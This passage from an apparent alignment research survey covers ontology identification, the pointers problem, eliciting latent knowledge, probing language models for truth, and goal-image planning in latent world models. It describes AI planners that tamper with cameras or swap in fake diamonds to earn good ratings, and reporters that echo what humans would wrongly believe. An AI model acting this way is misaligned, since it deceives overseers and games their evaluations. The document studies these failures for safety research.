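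The first term in the brackets tests whether the old model can stand in for the new one. It takes a state from the new model, translates it into the old model, predicts the effect of an action there, and translates the result back. The second term runs the same test in the other direction, and the last two compare predicted observations.

### The corridor

De Blanc tests the method on one example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares.

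His program searched for the maps by hill-climbing, which makes small improvements until none is left. It found several local optima, and this is the best $\phi$ from ten random starts, with two translated goals added below it:

| | New 1 (left end) | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 (right end) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
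| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if the goal was old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Score if the goal was old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |

The map matches the ends of the old corridor to the ends of the new one and splits the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares. The agent's goal, old square 4, becomes the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect.

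The fit is only approximate. In the new model, stepping right from the middle square leads to new square 4 with certainty. By way of the old model, the middle square becomes old 2 or old 3, stepping right leads to old 3 or old 4, and translating back gives new square 4 a probability of only 0.36. The right end gets 0.50, and most of the rest stays on the middle square. This prediction adds $-\ln 0.36$, or about 1.02, to the total that the program minimizes. Translating an end square into the other model and back nearly recovers it, as de Blanc observes of states in general, but the new middle square returns to itself with a probability of just 0.276 and is more likely to come back as one of its neighbours.

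The right end is also an easy goal, because the agent can see it. A goal of standing on old square 3, shown in the last row, is harder. That square was two steps from the left end and one step from the right end. In the longer corridor, new 3 is two steps from the left end and new 4 is one step from the right end. The method gives new 4 the full score and new 3 about half, which is correct if the designer chose the old square because it was one step from a window at the right end, but wrong if the reason was that it was two steps from a door at the left end. Neither model contains the designer's reason, so no method that compares only the models' structure could find it.

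The same limitation affects the cleaning robot. Suppose its old model has two states, clean and dirty, and both vacuuming and sweeping turn dirty into clean. A better model adds a third state, dirt under the rug, which looks clean and which neither tool can change. In this model, sweeping a dirty floor leads to the third state. De Blanc's criterion matches that state to the old state "clean", because both look clean and the robot's actions change neither. The translated goal therefore scores hidden dirt as highly as a clean floor, even though the new model represents the two separately and could have been used to fix the objective.

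Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) also think that de Blanc's method can fail. Their report, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is about getting a predictor to reveal what it has inferred about events off camera. They mainly worry that a translation could reproduce what a person would conclude from the video, even when the predictor has worked out that the video is misleading. They add that de Blanc did not claim a solution for the worst case. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and impractical for large models. It also does not cover new sensors, time steps of different lengths or continuous quantities.

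### Is the problem an artifact of writing goals by hand?

AIXI-atomic and the corridor agent both have a goal written directly in the terms of a model. A commenter on Arbital's article, probably Paul Christiano, argues that this causes the trouble. An indirect specification would define the goal through the agent's perceptions, for instance by having the agent learn what people mean by their words, instead of listing the parts of the model that matter. The process that first taught the agent what a "programmer" is could teach it again under a new theory of physics. More likely, the agent's beliefs about what the word refers to would adjust along with its other beliefs.

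For each model it considers possible, a planner could infer from the evidence which feature of that model people most likely mean by "diamond", and then count that feature in the forecast. If the model changed, the planner would repeat the inference.

A follow-up comment six months later goes further, arguing that the diamond goal is so easy to state that people are tempted to specify a model of the world and say what diamond is within it, which the commenter says everyone agrees is a dead end for real systems. The commenter reports that Bostrom had independently raised the same objection, and that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of this work began, fell back on a subtler justification when pressed, one the commenter had not seen fully worked out in public. The commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a real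 problem, but finds the diamond goal a strange way to describe it.

The objection is a good one, and an indirect goal might even make AIXI-atomic work. Suppose "diamond" means whatever caused the camera images that people labelled as diamonds. Under the giant-computer hypothesis, that cause is a kind of pattern in the simulation. Making more of those patterns means making more real diamonds in our world, so the agent would do its job despite being wrong about physics.

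But it would do so only if it picked the right cause. The memory hardware that stores the pattern also helps produce the images. The tutorial makes the same point about ordinary physics, where "the cause" of a picture of a diamond could be the diamond, the light reflected from it, the geological pressure that formed it, or the laws of physics. Several sets of labelled pictures might narrow this down, but the tutorial doesn't say which labels would pick out diamonds and no other white sparkly things once an agent is trying to maximize the result.

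Asking people about unclear cases leads to a similar difficulty, because the agent has to know whom to ask. If its goal defines programmers as things made of carbon atoms, it may lose track of them in the same crisis. The comment's answer is that an agent can identify programmers indirectly too. But Arbital points out that a definition referring only to a particular stream of sense data brings back the problems of goals over inputs, while a more general definition requires the agent to find the programmers in its model again.

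A stranger worry is called "Christiano's hack". A very advanced agent might reason that distant superintelligences could run many simulations of agents like itself, making almost anything the most probable cause of its observations and so changing what its goal refers to. This problem arises only if the agent takes such reasoning seriously, and it affects goals defined by causes but not goals written by hand.

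The objection therefore shows that AIXI-atomic is a poor forecast of how real systems will fail. Arbital lists ontology identification among the problems more likely to be avoided in practice, for instance if programmers can keep up with changes to the agent's representation. But a goal does not adjust just because beliefs do. A predictor may revise its beliefs about diamonds perfectly while the planner keeps using an evaluator trained on the old latents. Someone, or some training process, has to connect the objective to the revised concept.

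Christiano, Cotra and Xu later treat this connection as a central difficulty. They imagine a predictor that describes everything in terms of quarks. A person could describe diamond as some arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle. A search could then look for a function of the predictor's states that fits this description. This is an indirect specification of the kind the comment recommends, but the search might instead return a function that computes what people would believe about diamonds, which fits the same description. Christiano and colleagues credit MIRI researchers with taking an interest in ontology identification long before they did themselves. In Christiano and colleagues' version, the model does not have to change, because a predictor trained by today's methods may use terms unlike ours from the start.

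## Can the things people care about be found inside a learned model?

Suppose a program predicts a webcam's images perfectly, and the webcam watches a room with a diamond in it. The program probably represents the diamond somewhere, but an engineer who inspects it finds only numbers, with no labels showing which ones represent the diamond. Arbital calls this the problem of unknown representation. It remains even if the engineer knows exactly what diamonds are and the model never changes. The engineer can read the program's final output, because its format has to match the webcam's, but that doesn't help her interpret the steps in between. In the robot arm described earlier, those steps include a latent of 360,448 numbers for every camera frame.

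Arbital's proposed remedy is to restrict the predictor to hypotheses that people can read. AIXI-atomic also had a readable format, but its designers had fixed the list of atoms in advance. Under this proposal, the predictor would form its own categories in a rich language of objects, causes and similarities, and software could list them. Diamonds might be category 803,844. A second program would then find that category from a description (things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedron) or by identifying it as the cause of labelled pictures of diamonds.

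One candidate for the language is a dynamic Bayesian network, a graph of variables that change over time, with arrows from causes to effects. But such a network can simulate another program, and the diamond could then be hidden inside that program. Today's strongest predictors are neural networks, which have no readable format, so researchers mostly train an opaque model and then search inside it.

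### Valuing things that nobody sees

A designer could avoid the search by asking people to rate the forecasts. In *The Pointers Problem*, alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why this goes wrong. In his example, an AI system shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world a genocide is under way in a distant country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. A few other worlds include pictures of mass graves, probably from news reports, and the person ranks those low. Because the rankings depend on how the pictures look, as with the dirt under the rug, the system may infer that people want mass killings kept out of the news.

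In Wentworth's account, people's values depend on hidden variables in their own models of the world. These are things they infer and do not observe, such as whether a stranger is happy. (He calls them latent variables, which is the statistical term and is broader than the latents of a neural network.) If $h$ stands for the hidden variables and $U(h)$ for how much the person values them, a careful rating is at best

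$$E_{\text{person}}[\,U(h) \mid \text{pictures}\,],$$

the person's own estimate of the value, given the pictures. A planner can raise this number by improving $h$ or by choosing worlds whose pictures mislead.

Asking people to rate actions directly doesn't solve the problem. They would have to work out all of an action's consequences using an accurate model of the world, and the action would have to make sense in concepts they already have. Wentworth gives the example of a premodern thinker faced with genetic engineering.

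He concludes that a helpful system may predict badly if it plans with the person's model, but that a better model may not contain the things the person values. Wanting ghosts to be happy is the extreme case, since the word "ghost" probably refers to nothing in the world. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

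The name comes from earlier posts by Abram Demski, who separates several difficulties that are easy to confuse. People cannot think through a whole world, even in their own terms. Their choices fit many different sets of values, so observing those choices is not enough to identify what they value. The machine may lack their concepts. And for a system that aims at "whatever people value", the easiest route might be to change what they value.

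Demski suggests that the machine doesn't need to share a person's concept if the person has good reason to think its estimates are better than their own. A patient may think of depression as one condition, while a psychiatrist thinks of it as a cluster of symptoms that reinforce each other. The patient can still trust the psychiatrist's judgment about whether the depression has lifted. But that trust needs some basis, and it isn't obvious what the basis would be for a neural network.

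### Asking the predictor

Christiano and colleagues propose training the predictor to answer questions. They imagine the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. The system's planner searches for sequences of actions that are predicted to produce camera footage people would rate highly. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

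To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so the information should be somewhere inside it. The obvious way to elicit this latent knowledge is to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People supply the training answers for easy cases, where a weak AI system runs the vault and they can see everything that happens.

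Two different reporters fit this training data. A direct translator looks up where the predictor represents the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

| What happens | Human answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief visibly takes it | No | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

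The first two rows are easy cases that both reporters get right, so the training error cannot distinguish the reporters. If the people labeling the data ever make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies the mistake.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator. Training could penalize complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator becomes more complicated as the predictor grows, and with a large enough predictor it is more complicated than the simulator. A penalty on computing time can fail in much the same way. AI assistants could help people understand and label harder cases, but training may give the predictor knowledge that people could not reach through assisted research with comparable resources.

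The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses another idea: training could reward reporters whose answers vary more, for instance with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could earn this reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and then describing that situation. Its answers would vary without depending on what actually happened to the diamond.

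*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on labels from many levels of oversight and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. Nobody can provide labels at the ideal level, so the model has to extrapolate to it. It might instead extrapolate to an extremely attentive person whom a fake could still fool.

These counterexamples are deliberately worst cases. Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe one plausible model on which it fails, so their arguments don't show how often it would fail in practice.

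### Reading knowledge out of real models

When researchers say that a model "knows" something, they may mean that its activations contain the information, or that someone can read it out using the labels they have. For planning, the reading must also stay correct when the planner searches for the plans that score best by that reading.

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's activations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used probes on 96 "quirky" models, which they made by fine-tuning eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions. Each quirky model answers correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and makes a systematic error when it mentions Bob. With Bob in the prompt, for instance, a model labels a sum as correct when its first digit is one too high.

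The correct answers can still be read from the model when the prompt names Bob. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap between untruthful and truthful performance. But nobody has those labels in the situation Christiano and colleagues worry about, so Mallen and colleagues also trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The best method recovered 75% of the gap on average, with 81% on addition and 40% on a set of science questions.

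This result makes a direct translator seem more achievable. Alice's labels fit both "the correct answer" and "what the model is about to say", and probes on the networks' middle layers mostly learned the correct answer. However, Bob's errors follow simple rules that pretrained models learned through light fine-tuning. People's mistakes about a vault they can't understand might be much harder to separate from the truth.

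Some methods use no labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) searches for a set of answers that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. For school mathematics problems and TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, fine-tuning on these answers worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. The method also produced an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that performed about as well as its human-supervised counterpart.

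Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such tests are too easy, because truth is often the most prominent feature of the data. They built harder tests for a cheaper relative of that method and for several kinds of probe, including one trained on labelled easy examples:

- When a prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points.
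- When asked which political statements were factually correct, nearly all methods sorted them more by political leaning than by accuracy.
- When at least 99% of the computer commands in the training set were safe, every method that learned from that set was poor at spotting malicious ones. The probe trained on easy examples did well on a 70-billion-parameter model, ranking a safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time, but managed only 67% on a smaller model.
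- The methods were about as confident about normative political claims as about mathematics.

The last result matters for anyone who wants to use a model to judge whether an outcome is good. A method that finds a confident "true" or "false" for every statement will do so even when people disagree about values or the question has no settled answer.

A simple change of wording can make a probe fail. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on plain factual statements were almost perfect from the fourth layer onwards. On negated versions of the same kind of statement, the probes from layers 4 to 10 labelled nearly all true statements false and false ones true. Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds of statement.

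A high score can also come from the input and not from anything the model has worked out. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each probe with a floor, which is how well simple features of the input predict the same fact without the model. The useful number is the share of the remaining room that the probe recovers:

$$\frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. Garg applied this to four well-known studies, including one of a network trained on sequences of moves in Othello, a board game in which discs change colour when the opponent surrounds them.

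| What the probe predicts | Floor (accuracy) | Probe (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether translations are correct, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Othello board, as "mine" or "theirs" | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Othello board, as black or white | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| A user's age, gender, education and status | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The first two rows are strong evidence that the networks compute something beyond the surface of the input. The user probes are weak evidence, because the role-played conversations practically state the answers. The location probes fall in between. For places around the world, probes on Llama-2 achieved 63–77% of the possible improvement over the floor, but within New York City they did no better than a method that used only fragments of the place names.

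### When something pushes on the reading

Suppose a probe for "the diamond is in the vault" is wrong about one plan in a thousand, and a search rolls out 9,000 plans, none of which protects the diamond. The probe will give a false positive on about nine of them, and the planner will choose one of those nine. A probe's accuracy on typical plans is therefore weak evidence that it is right about the plan the planner selects.

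*When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (Brodjian, Hobley and Perona, 2026) studies a network trained on "Rayworld", an artificial world in which two discs move at constant speed. The network sees only a line of 128 pixels and learns to predict the next line. A linear probe reads the discs' positions and velocities from the network with a score of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

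They then tried to "teleport" a disc by changing the network's internal state. They could shift the state until the probe read the new position exactly, but the network didn't predict an image with the disc there. On a scale from −1 (the prediction fits the old position) to +1 (it fits the new one), the best edit with this probe reached only −0.10. Another method, which learned to map the discs' true state to the network's internal state, reached +0.59. So some internal states do produce the moved disc, but editing the state to match the probe doesn't find them.

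Edits with a probe worked well in standard Othello (+0.82). In a variant where discs never change colour, every edit failed, although a probe read the board perfectly, even from an untrained network. A disc's colour in that variant depends only on its square, so the network never needs to represent colour separately.

These results show that a probe's reading can change without a corresponding change in the model's predictions. But Brodjian and colleagues edited internal states directly, while a planner can reach only the states that follow from some sequence of actions. Their experiment is a reason to distrust a probe as an objective, but it doesn't measure how often a planner would produce this mismatch.

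Their explanation is that a predictor has to keep only the distinctions that affect its predictions. Two histories that lead to the same future observations can share one internal state, even if the world behind them differs. This suggests that a variable will be easier to control if accurate predictions depend on it. In a version of Rayworld with eight pixels, they changed the viewpoint at every step and made the network set its internal state before it received the next viewpoint. The score for edits made with the linear probe rose from +0.21 to +0.55.

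### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The world may be structured so that predictors need many of the variables people care about. This hope is called the natural abstractions hypothesis. In Wentworth's example, an observer who looks at one tree learns something about other trees, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognize the pattern.

*Natural Latents* (2025) works out conditions under which a hidden variable in one model is guaranteed to have a translation in another. For two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$, an exact natural latent $\Lambda$ is a variable that either observation determines on its own,

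$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2),$$

and that accounts for everything they have in common, so that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda$.

If a banknote is torn in two, with the serial number printed on both halves and unrelated stains on each, the serial number is a natural latent. Another model might explain the two halves with a different hidden variable, $M$, that also makes them independent once $M$ is known. Then $M$ must determine the serial number, because otherwise one half would still give information about the other. We can therefore recover the serial number from the second model, however strange that model is.

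Many useful variables do not meet the exact conditions. Two unreliable thermometers in the same room give related readings, but neither reading determines the temperature, so the temperature is not an exact natural latent of the pair. If we replaced each thermometer with a group of a hundred, either group's average would come close to determining it. *Natural Latents* notes that the interesting cases are usually approximate, and that some sets of observations have no natural latent. The argument also requires $M$ to account for the connection between the observations, and it does not provide a method for finding $M$ among a network's activations.

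Evidence from language models is mixed. *Asking without Telling* (2020) examined how early language networks such as BERT group words and phrases when no categories are given in advance. Some of the resulting categories were familiar, such as whether a name refers to a person, but others didn't fit the standard scheme, such as a division between large and small numbers.

The essay *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that whether an AI system would learn the same concepts as people depends on the kind of concept. Once a system can reliably pick out dogs, a more advanced one probably won't find a better way to do it than by the features people use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are less stable, since scientists keep replacing theirs with more useful ones, and an advanced AI system might do the same much faster. Other concepts, such as that of a pawn, exist only because of a human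 purpose, in this case playing chess.

In this respect, promises, marriages and fair trials are more like pawns than dogs. A model trained on human writing encounters such concepts constantly, and according to the essay there is some truth in the view that learning a language means learning the concepts it contains. A predictor trained only on video of a robot arm encounters nothing comparable that would lead it to form them.

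## How much of a goal can a picture express?

A goal image lets an operator set a goal without knowing which numbers in the model's latent represent the cup, because the planner only compares one list of numbers with another.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, write the method in four short formulas:

$$\hat z_0 = \mathrm{enc}(o_0), \qquad \hat z_t = p(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_g = \mathrm{enc}(o_g), \qquad C = \lVert \hat z_T - z_g \rVert^2$$

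Here $o_0$ is the current image, $o_g$ the goal image, "enc" the encoder, $p$ the predictor, $a$ an action and $T$ the last step of the rollout. As with the robot arm in *V-JEPA 2*, the planner searches for the actions whose final forecast is closest to the goal's latent, but the cost $C$ uses squared differences instead of absolute ones. In both cases the planner has no other information about the goal, so the goal includes everything the encoder records from the picture and nothing else.

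### From pixels to latents

Early systems compared pixels. According to *Deep Visual Foresight for Planning Robot Motion* (2016), researchers had until then demonstrated planning toward goal images only on simple synthetic images, or without showing that it worked for new objects. *Self-Supervised Visual Planning with Temporal Skip Connections* (2017) describes a robot that needs no goal image. The user clicks on a pixel of an object and on its destination, for instance 10 cm to the left, and the predictor forecasts where the pixel will move.

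Ebert, Finn and colleagues (2018) explain in *Visual Foresight* that when a planner compares a predicted image with a goal image pixel by pixel, the arm and its shadows dominate the error because they cover far more of the image than a small object does. The planner often moved the arm to its position in the goal image and ignored the object.

Suppose the planner checks only two numbers against the goal image, the positions of a cup and the arm. In the goal image, the cup is at 3 and the arm is at 8. The cup starts at 0.

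| Plan | Cup ends at | Arm ends at | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the arm and leave the cup alone | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Push the cup into place and stop | 3 | 3 | 25 |
| Push the cup into place, then move the arm away | 3 | 8 | 0 |

A perfect search would find the plan whose outcome exactly matches the goal image. But that plan is the longest, and a planner that searches only a few steps ahead will leave the cup alone. Irrelevant details in a goal image therefore do the most harm when the search can't reach an exact match.

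DINO-WM replaced pixels with features from DINOv2, an image encoder already trained on a very large set of photographs. Zhou and colleagues tested it in six simulated environments, including mazes, a rope and a pile of loose particles. *V-JEPA 2* applied the method to real robot arms in two laboratories that were not in its training data. The arm always reached the position shown in a picture. It grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, and picked up and placed the cup in 80% and the box in 65%.

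In *LeWorldModel*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) trained a much smaller model directly from pixels in a few hours on one graphics card. Its latent represents a whole image with 192 numbers. The model plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, and outperforms it on two of four tasks, including Push-T, which uses the T-shaped block.

These systems work best when the goal is close. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning*, compare goals 25 steps away with goals 50 steps away. On Push-T, DINO-WM's success rate falls from 74% to 14% and LeWorldModel's from 96% to 60%. (The 25-step figures come from earlier papers and the 50-step figures from new runs of 50 episodes, so the size of the drop is approximate.)

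Comparing latents instead of pixels reduces the problem of the robot arm dominating the cost, but may not remove it. The cost in *V-JEPA 2* adds up differences over a 16 by 16 grid, so an arm that covers fifty cells can still outweigh a cup that covers three.

### Details that a picture fixes by accident

A photograph records the light, the background and the position of everything in view, whether or not the operator cares about them. The robot can't match some of these details. If the operator took the picture in the morning and the robot works in the evening, no plan will reproduce the light. This mismatch may change how the planner ranks its plans, because a learned latent may not have a separate number for brightness. If it did, the mismatch would add the same amount to every plan's score and leave the ranking unchanged.

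Fu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Parsimonious Latents*, point out that pretrained image features encode textures, lighting and backgrounds that make no difference to control, such as the colour of the walls when a robot is crossing a room. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that changing only the background of a simulated maze lowered DINO-WM's success rate by 10% to 40% of its original value. In *MotionJEPA* (2026), a wood-grain background substantially lowered LeWorldModel's success rate, and *stable-worldmodel* (2026) finds sharp drops for most of the models it tests, even after mild visual changes. An unfamiliar background can make the model's predictions less accurate as well as distort the measured distance to the goal, so these results do not show how much of the drop in success comes from the goal image.

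*Know Thyself* (2021) tested two controllers that differed only in their planning cost. The five goal images were the last frames of videos of people pushing objects, so each contained a human arm. The controller that compared all the pixels failed on all five goals, while the one that left out the part of the image covered by the robot achieved all five.

Leaving out a region works if someone knows in advance which region is irrelevant. It doesn't help when the goal is a relation between objects, such as a cup in front of a plate, wherever the plate is. For such goals, Ebert and colleagues trained a classifier that learns from a few pictures of successful outcomes. If the positions of the cup and plate vary from picture to picture, the classifier can learn that only their relation matters. They gave credit only to predictions above a confidence threshold, to limit the effect of false positives.

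The operator also needs a picture of a scene that does not exist yet. Researchers can arrange the scene by hand, photograph it and undo their work, but someone who wants a robot to tidy a kitchen gains nothing if they have to tidy it first. Image editors can produce the picture from the current scene and a written instruction. Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, gave edited pictures to two pretrained robot controllers in a simulator. The robot's success rate correlated strongly with whether the picture showed the right object in the right final state (a rank correlation of about 0.9), but not with how photorealistic the picture was (about zero).

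General-purpose editors sometimes changed or invented objects that the instruction had not mentioned. On chains of five tasks, one of the controllers succeeded 4.4% of the time with pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image and 30.9% of the time with pictures from a smaller editor that first marks where the object is and where it should end up. These controllers learned from examples how to act on a goal image, which may have taught them to ignore surface details such as lighting. A planner that measures plain latent distance has no such training, so unrealistic lighting might affect it more.

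### Goals that do not fit in a picture

The planner cannot distinguish two situations that look the same in the picture. *Rearrangement* (2020), which proposes a standard test for household robots, notes that a goal image doesn't specify where out-of-view objects should go, and that it is a poor way to ask for one object to be placed inside another. For example, a photograph of a closed drawer looks the same whether the keys are in the drawer or under the sofa. The position of a visible object can also be ambiguous. Ebert and colleagues found that one camera view cannot fully specify a position in three dimensions, so they added a second camera for tasks that involved lifting.

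Conditions are harder to express in a picture. Suppose someone wants the window closed if it rains and open otherwise. A picture can show a closed window and rain outside, but a robot that aims for this picture on a dry day will close the window anyway, since that is the part it can match. The owner could supply two pictures and a rule for choosing between them, but the condition would then be expressed by the rule.

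If either of two outcomes is acceptable, the planner can measure the distance to both pictures and use the smaller one:

$$C = \min\left(\lVert \hat z_T - z_1 \rVert^2,\; \lVert \hat z_T - z_2 \rVert^2\right)$$

Averaging the latents of two acceptable outcomes would not work, because the average may not correspond to either one. If a cup can go at either end of a shelf, the planner might aim for the middle.

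A picture also shows one particular amount. In DINO-WM's task with loose particles, the goal image shows all of them gathered into a square of a particular size and position. The robot can score well by copying that arrangement, but no photograph can express "as many as possible". If a picture shows ten apples in a basket and the robot finds twelve, putting all twelve in the basket matches the picture less well than stopping at ten.

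A goal picture can only partly express a prohibition. *Vision-Language Model Predictive Control for Manipulation Planning and Trajectory Generation* (2025) uses the instruction to put a bottle in a bowl while watching out for a cup. A cost function based on distance to the goal image draws the robot straight toward the bowl, sometimes before it has picked up the bottle, so the system separately identifies the next sub-goal and the objects to avoid. The goal image shows the cup upright, which discourages plans that leave it knocked over, but doesn't rule out knocking it over, spilling its contents out of view, and setting it upright again.

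Clicking on pixels can express this kind of prohibition better. To keep an obstacle still, users of *Visual Foresight* marked the same pixel on it as both start and destination. The planner applies this goal at every step of the rollout, so it also penalizes moving the obstacle and putting it back. In eight test arrangements, using images 64 pixels wide, the robot on average brought the target object 10.6 pixels closer to its destination and moved the obstacle 1.5 pixels from its place.

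The operator also cannot specify how bad each failure is, because the planner ranks outcomes by their distance from the goal in latent space. A broken vase in the right place may have a latent closer to the goal than an intact vase 20 centimetres away. A planner choosing between those two outcomes could break the vase, although almost anyone would prefer it intact in the wrong place.

Finally, a picture of an outcome leaves out how the outcome came about. A photograph of a full fridge does not show whether someone bought the food or stole it. In one robot task in *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026), the robot has to open a drawer that a cup is blocking, and its goal image is a picture of the opened drawer. The image does not specify that the cup should be moved first. Success depends only on how far the drawer opens, so a run that knocked the cup to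 the floor could still count as a success.

Intermediate pictures can show a planner part of the route to the goal. For its pick-and-place tasks, *V-JEPA 2* used one picture of the arm grasping the object, one of the object near its destination, and one of the final scene. The planner spent 4 steps on the first picture, 10 on the second and 4 on the last, whether or not it had reached each one. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) allows up to two goals per task, one after the other, each pictured from three camera views. It reports 86.1% success over 108 simulated cases with a predictor that represents objects separately, compared with 35.2% for a newer version of V-JEPA 2. But the person who chooses the intermediate pictures has already done part of the planning. Even in a simple maze, the ball may have to move away from the goal before it can get there, and Mylonas and Spyropoulos found that a spot just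 across the wall from the goal can score well on plain latent distance.

### Comparing the score with what happens

A picture can express some goals, such as a ball at a certain place in a maze seen from above. Even for these goals, a smaller latent distance to the goal may not mean a better outcome. Success rates do not settle whether it does, because a planner can succeed with a poor distance measure by searching widely or by correcting its mistakes as it goes.

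Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, measured the score directly. They took two published models, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM, which share an image encoder but have different predictors, and left both unchanged. (The score in these models is mostly the distance between image latents. It also compares a reading of the agent's own state, such as its position, with a weight of 0.1.) The models planned in 144 episodes of each of four simulated tasks:

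- PointMaze, where a ball has to reach a place in a U-shaped maze
- Wall, where an agent has to go through a door into another room
- Push-T
- a MetaWorld task, where a robot arm has to reach past a wall

A deployed robot can carry out only one plan from a given starting point, but a simulator can be reset to the same point, so Zhang and Li executed 64 candidate plans in each episode and recorded where each one led. They defined the true cost $J$ of a plan as its final distance from the goal divided by the largest distance that counts as success, so a plan succeeds if $J$ is below 1.

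They then calculated how much the planner loses by trusting the score. In episode $i$, let $\hat c_i$ be the candidate with the best score, $J_i^*$ the lowest true cost of any candidate, and $\bar J_i$ the average true cost. The normalised regret is

$$\mathrm{NR} = \frac{\sum_i \big(J_i(\hat c_i) - J_i^*\big)}{\sum_i \big(\bar J_i - J_i^*\big)}.$$

The regret is 0 if the score always picks the best candidate and 1 if it does no better than a random pick. Suppose three plans have true costs of 0.5, 1.1 and 2.9, which average 1.5. If the score picks the plan with a cost of 1.1, the regret is 0.6 divided by 1.0, or 0.6. The planner has done better than chance but missed the goal, even though one of the plans would have succeeded.

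The results on PointMaze are much like this example. Among the candidates from the last round of a small search, JEPA-WM's regret was 0.61. In one episode, the top-scored plan had a latent distance of 0.614 and missed the goal, while a plan with a distance of 0.627 reached it. Among candidates from the first round, before any selection, the regret was only 0.39. Zhang and Li suggest that the last candidates are hard to rank because the search has already used the same score to select them, so they differ mainly in ways the score does not distinguish well.

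The next table gives JEPA-WM's success rates in percent. The small search scores 320 plans, and the full search, which the published system uses, scores 9,000.

| Task and search | Any final candidate succeeds | Top-scored candidate succeeds | Random final candidate succeeds | One plan, no replanning | With replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze, small | 90.3 | 56.2 | 34.0 | 61.8 | 89.6 |
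| PointMaze, full | 91.7 | 75.7 | 76.9 | 77.1 | 91.0 |
| Push-T, small | 26.4 | 18.1 | 1.8 | 12.5 | 36.1 |
| Push-T, full | 68.8 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 68.1 |
| Wall, small | 36.1 | 29.9 | 3.9 | 27.1 | 54.9 |
| Wall, full | 84.0 | 74.3 | 71.7 | 73.6 | 87.5 |

(The "one plan" column differs from the top-scored candidate because CEM executes the average of its best candidates, which it never scores.)

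With the small search on PointMaze, the planner had at least one successful candidate in 90.3% of episodes, but its top-scored candidate succeeded in 56.2%. After the full search, the top-scored candidate did no better than a random one from the final round. Replanning after every action raised success to 91.0%, so the overall success rate doesn't show how little the final choice among candidates contributed.

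The score is still useful. The random candidate comes from a group selected by score over 30 rounds. In the first round of the small search, before any selection, only about 10% of PointMaze candidates and about 0.1% of Push-T candidates succeeded. Selecting by score raised those rates to roughly 77% and 67% in the final groups. The score can be used to separate promising regions from hopeless ones, but it is much worse for choosing between two plans that both look good.

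### Is the forecast wrong, or the distance?

A bad ranking could come from wrong forecasts or from a distance that ranks correct forecasts badly. To separate the two, Zhang and Li bypassed the predictor. They executed each candidate, encoded the image it really led to, and measured the distance from that image to the goal image. As a further check, they measured the distance to the goal of a different episode. These are the regrets for JEPA-WM on the last round of candidates:

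| Task | Forecast image | Actual image | Actual image, wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 0.61 | 0.06 | 1.25 |
| Wall | 0.38 | 0.25 | 1.15 |
| Push-T | 0.58 | 0.53 | 1.05 |
| MetaWorld | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

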